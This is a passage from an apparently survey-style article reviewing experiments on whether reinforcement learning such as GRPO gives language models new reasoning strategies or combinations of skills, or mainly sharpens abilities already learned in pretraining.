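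Failing on every test problem is better evidence, but the base model's average success rate could still be as high as 0.023%, even with no success in 12,800 attempts. The run without a warm-up failed, which suggests that the true rate was lower.

The underlying strategy was probably not new. A standard way to find a sequence is to build a finite-state machine that tracks how much of it has appeared so far, and Sun and colleagues say that the game resembles building such machines. Qwen's training data almost certainly described them, so the model may have learned how to build them in an unfamiliar language.

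Another experiment fits this explanation. Instead of receiving partial rewards, models trained on easy puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families. Those that practised recognising repeated patterns later mastered HAS, but those that practised reading colours as binary numbers did not, although the two families were about equally hard. On a harder family called PREPEND, no program ever passed every test during training, even with partial rewards.

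### Composing known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of 25 functions that transform strings and have meaningless names such as func_16. The model saw the definitions only while generating its own training examples, and afterwards had to predict outputs from the names alone. The researchers then applied GRPO to nested pairs such as func_15(func_16('abc')), training on some of the functions and testing on the others.

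The trained model got 64% of the held-out pairs right. It also solved about 30% of problems with three nested functions and 15% of those with four, although it had never trained on more than two. Training with GRPO on single functions left accuracy on problems with three near zero. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, used the same training pairs but never got above 2.6% on problems with three functions.

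On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model shrank as both got more attempts, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks. On harder problems with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

The model's mistakes help to show that it learned to combine functions it already knew. On problems with three functions, more than half of the starting model's responses ignored the nesting, and more than 35% misunderstood it. After GRPO on pairs of functions, no response ignored the nesting, and the most common failure was getting a single function wrong.

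Llama may have been able to do that before, too. Its pretraining data must have included nested function calls, and the first training stage, which used only single functions, may have trained it to ignore nesting. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that new composition is hard to distinguish from the amplification of old patterns in a large pretrained model.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number problems. GRPO on the string functions, with no Countdown problems, raised this to 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely. The string training apparently taught a general habit of working through combined steps, which is useful only when the model knows the steps.

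*Select and Improve* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Its models learned to solve single arithmetic problems and were then trained with GRPO on chains of three to five. GRPO helped a lot if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise not at all. A likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues started GRPO on the shortest possible combinations, which their model must sometimes have solved. The models in *Select and Improve* went straight to chains of three or more, where a group of eight attempts may never have contained a right answer.

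*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combinations of functions reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%, with half the token budget of the direct run. Most of the gain therefore came from supervised examples. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses the same string task and also finds that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improves composition at several depths.

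However, training a model on individual skills may not be enough to teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that transfer in the other direction was weaker.

### How much pretraining has to supply

The difficulty of the training problems can determine which side of the dispute an experiment seems to support. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained them with GRPO on problems in one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

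On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. On problems with more than 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally. This training also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's accuracy was close to zero. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too easy or much too hard.

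*Select and Improve* found something similar in its model that could only reason backward. After further training on problems as easy as those in supervised fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on harder problems with an unknown starting number fell from 38.9% to 25.6%. Training on the harder problems instead raised accuracy to 96.0%, as described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much pretraining data a model needs from a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Pretraining covered long problems in the first setting but only two-operation problems in the second. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, GRPO couldn't carry the longer reasoning over to it. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens.

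The longer problems use the same operations as the shorter ones, so the model didn't need a new elementary strategy to solve them. It had to combine more operations and make fewer mistakes. With the same amount of compute, adding a stage of next-token training on similar problems before GRPO beat GRPO alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

In their main experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step a model wrote. They used an artificial grammar in which each of 20 letters can expand into one or more short strings, and pretrained a transformer on random chains of expansions and contractions, applied one rule at a time. They then used GRPO to reward the model for contracting a long word to a particular letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more than 256 tokens, so the model needs shortcuts.

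Suppose the rules allow ae to contract to c, bc to a, and dff to b. The trained model used two kinds of shortcut:

- A macro merges successive contractions. It rewrites bae directly as a, skipping the intermediate step bc.
- A parallel contraction applies separate rules at once, rewriting dffae as bc.

The pretraining data never presented either kind as a single step. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level, the base model solved 10 problems at the easiest level and 3, 1, 0 and 0 at the successively harder ones. All 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels failed, which puts its average success rate there below about 0.01%. The trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about iteration 12,500. By the end of training, most of the macros in the model's solutions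 were ones it had used before.

The reward checked the format and the final letter but not the rewrites in between, so invalid shortcuts could also earn it. GRPO still favoured valid ones because it compares successes with failures. Suppose n of the G attempts in a group succeed, and a certain rewrite appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO's push towards that rewrite is proportional to

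k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in 1 of the successes and 6 of the failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. Because the difference is negative, GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on successes, so it would reinforce the rewrite found in the one success. In the experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO and stopped improving sooner.

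Pretraining still mattered, because GRPO found shortcuts reliably only if the pretraining data often contained several contractions in a row. When the data had just as many contractions but fewer consecutive ones, macros and parallel contractions remained rare. The model seems to need training on such sequences before it can compress them.

This is good evidence of new combinations, since the pretraining data can't have contained them as finished steps. It is less clear whether they amount to a new strategy. With a larger token budget, applying one rule at a time would solve the harder problems too, so the trained model may have found a shorter way to write an old method. Part of its lead over the base model comes from learning to work toward a target, which random chains don't teach. The base model failed on 6 of 16 even among the easiest problems, where the one-rule method fits the budget.

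The Boolean circuit experiment mentioned earlier tested the same idea in Qwen3-4B. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the logic gates arbitrary names and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. GRPO then produced macros, which the model applied correctly to circuits with new variable names. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also used a shortcut that training never required, replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with X. Qwen had probably already learned this identity under the usual gate names, so renaming the gates reduces but doesn't remove the uncertainty about its prior knowledge.

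### Joining skills and changing methods

*OMEGA* (2025) separates three kinds of generalisation in mathematics. Exploratory problems require the model to apply a known skill to a harder case, compositional problems require it to combine two skills it practised separately, and transformative problems require a different approach. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%. But models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem required both, and accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings.

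Yuan and colleagues suggest that these models failed to combine skills because their training never rewarded it. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a similar test in DELTA, a model did combine skills it had practised separately. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, practising six skills one at a time, such as handling gravity or a moving container. After 300 training steps, it solved 60–70% of the problems in three combinations of two skills, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues think skills are easier to combine in programming because the model can merge two pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may need an idea that joins the two skills.

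The same model stayed near zero on DELTA's transformative problems, which include starting conditions that make an object bounce in a repeating path. A correct general simulator should handle these too, so the failures may come from special cases in the code rather than a missing idea. *OMEGA* tests more clearly whether a model can change its method.

How the parts of a solution fit together also affects what a model learns. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represent Countdown solutions as trees in which each branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes that were new to them. They mastered balanced expressions like (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations nested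 on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

### Training on puzzles, testing on mathematics

Another approach is to leave the base model's knowledge alone and control what the later training could have taught it. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on logic puzzles and then took mathematics tests. It first learned from puzzle solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then went through reinforcement learning with partial credit for boards that were partly right. The table shows results on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult mathematics problems:

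| Stage | pass@32 | Hypotheses per response | Backtracks per response | Longest run of set-up, calculation and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | almost none | almost none | not given |
| After fine-tuning on puzzles | 23% | 2.0 | 0.41 | 3.2 segments |
| After reinforcement learning | 29% | 0.6 | 0.08 | 6.6 segments |

After reinforcement learning, the model carried an approach further but was less likely to try another. Maniparambil and colleagues compared its solutions to problems it solved both before and after this training. It usually executed an approach better afterward, but seldom changed which approaches it tried. They then added a bonus for correct puzzle solutions to which the fine-tuned model would assign a low probability. The bonus restored much of the hypothesising and backtracking, and pass@32 reached 36%.

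The habits came mostly from the DeepSeek solutions, so the model learned them largely through distillation. The 6-point gain from ordinary reinforcement learning is six problems, which could be chance. The 20-point gain over the whole process is much less likely to be chance, although the published counts of 29 problems gained and 5 lost imply 24 points. The base model's responses were also very short, averaging 2.8 segments against 19.6 after fine-tuning. It might have solved some of these problems with more than 32 attempts, or with a prompt that made it reason for longer.

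### From small models to large ones

Some of these findings also hold in larger models. Ni and colleagues repeated their alphabet test on a model with half a billion parameters, and GRPO again achieved nothing unless the model had already seen the new symbols. Abdulsalam and colleagues found macros in both their small transformer and Qwen3-4B.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tests composition on ordinary problems with models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. It chains problems together so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. After training on chains of two, the models did better on chains of three than models trained on separate problems:

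| Model size | Trained on separate problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These figures are average accuracy over eight attempts, so they could reflect greater reliability rather than expansion. The chains also specify which problems to join and in what order, whereas finding the right combination is often the hard part of an ordinary mathematics problem.

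A small transformer that has seen only two string operations has very little to build on, while a large model pretrained on much of the web has weak versions of many reasoning steps. The complete failures reported by Ni and colleagues are therefore probably less common in large models, and new combinations of steps may be easier to reach.

The training runs also differ in how many attempts each problem gets. The DELTA run on HAS drew 48 problems per step from a set of 742, so each problem got about 470 attempts during the flat phase alone. In the mathematics run by Cheng and colleagues, each problem got about 34. Sun and colleagues point out that in a large mixed dataset, a model may not sample any single hard problem often enough to learn it. A strategy that emerges when a model practises one family of puzzles for hundreds of steps might therefore never appear in ordinary training, even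 if the model could learn it.
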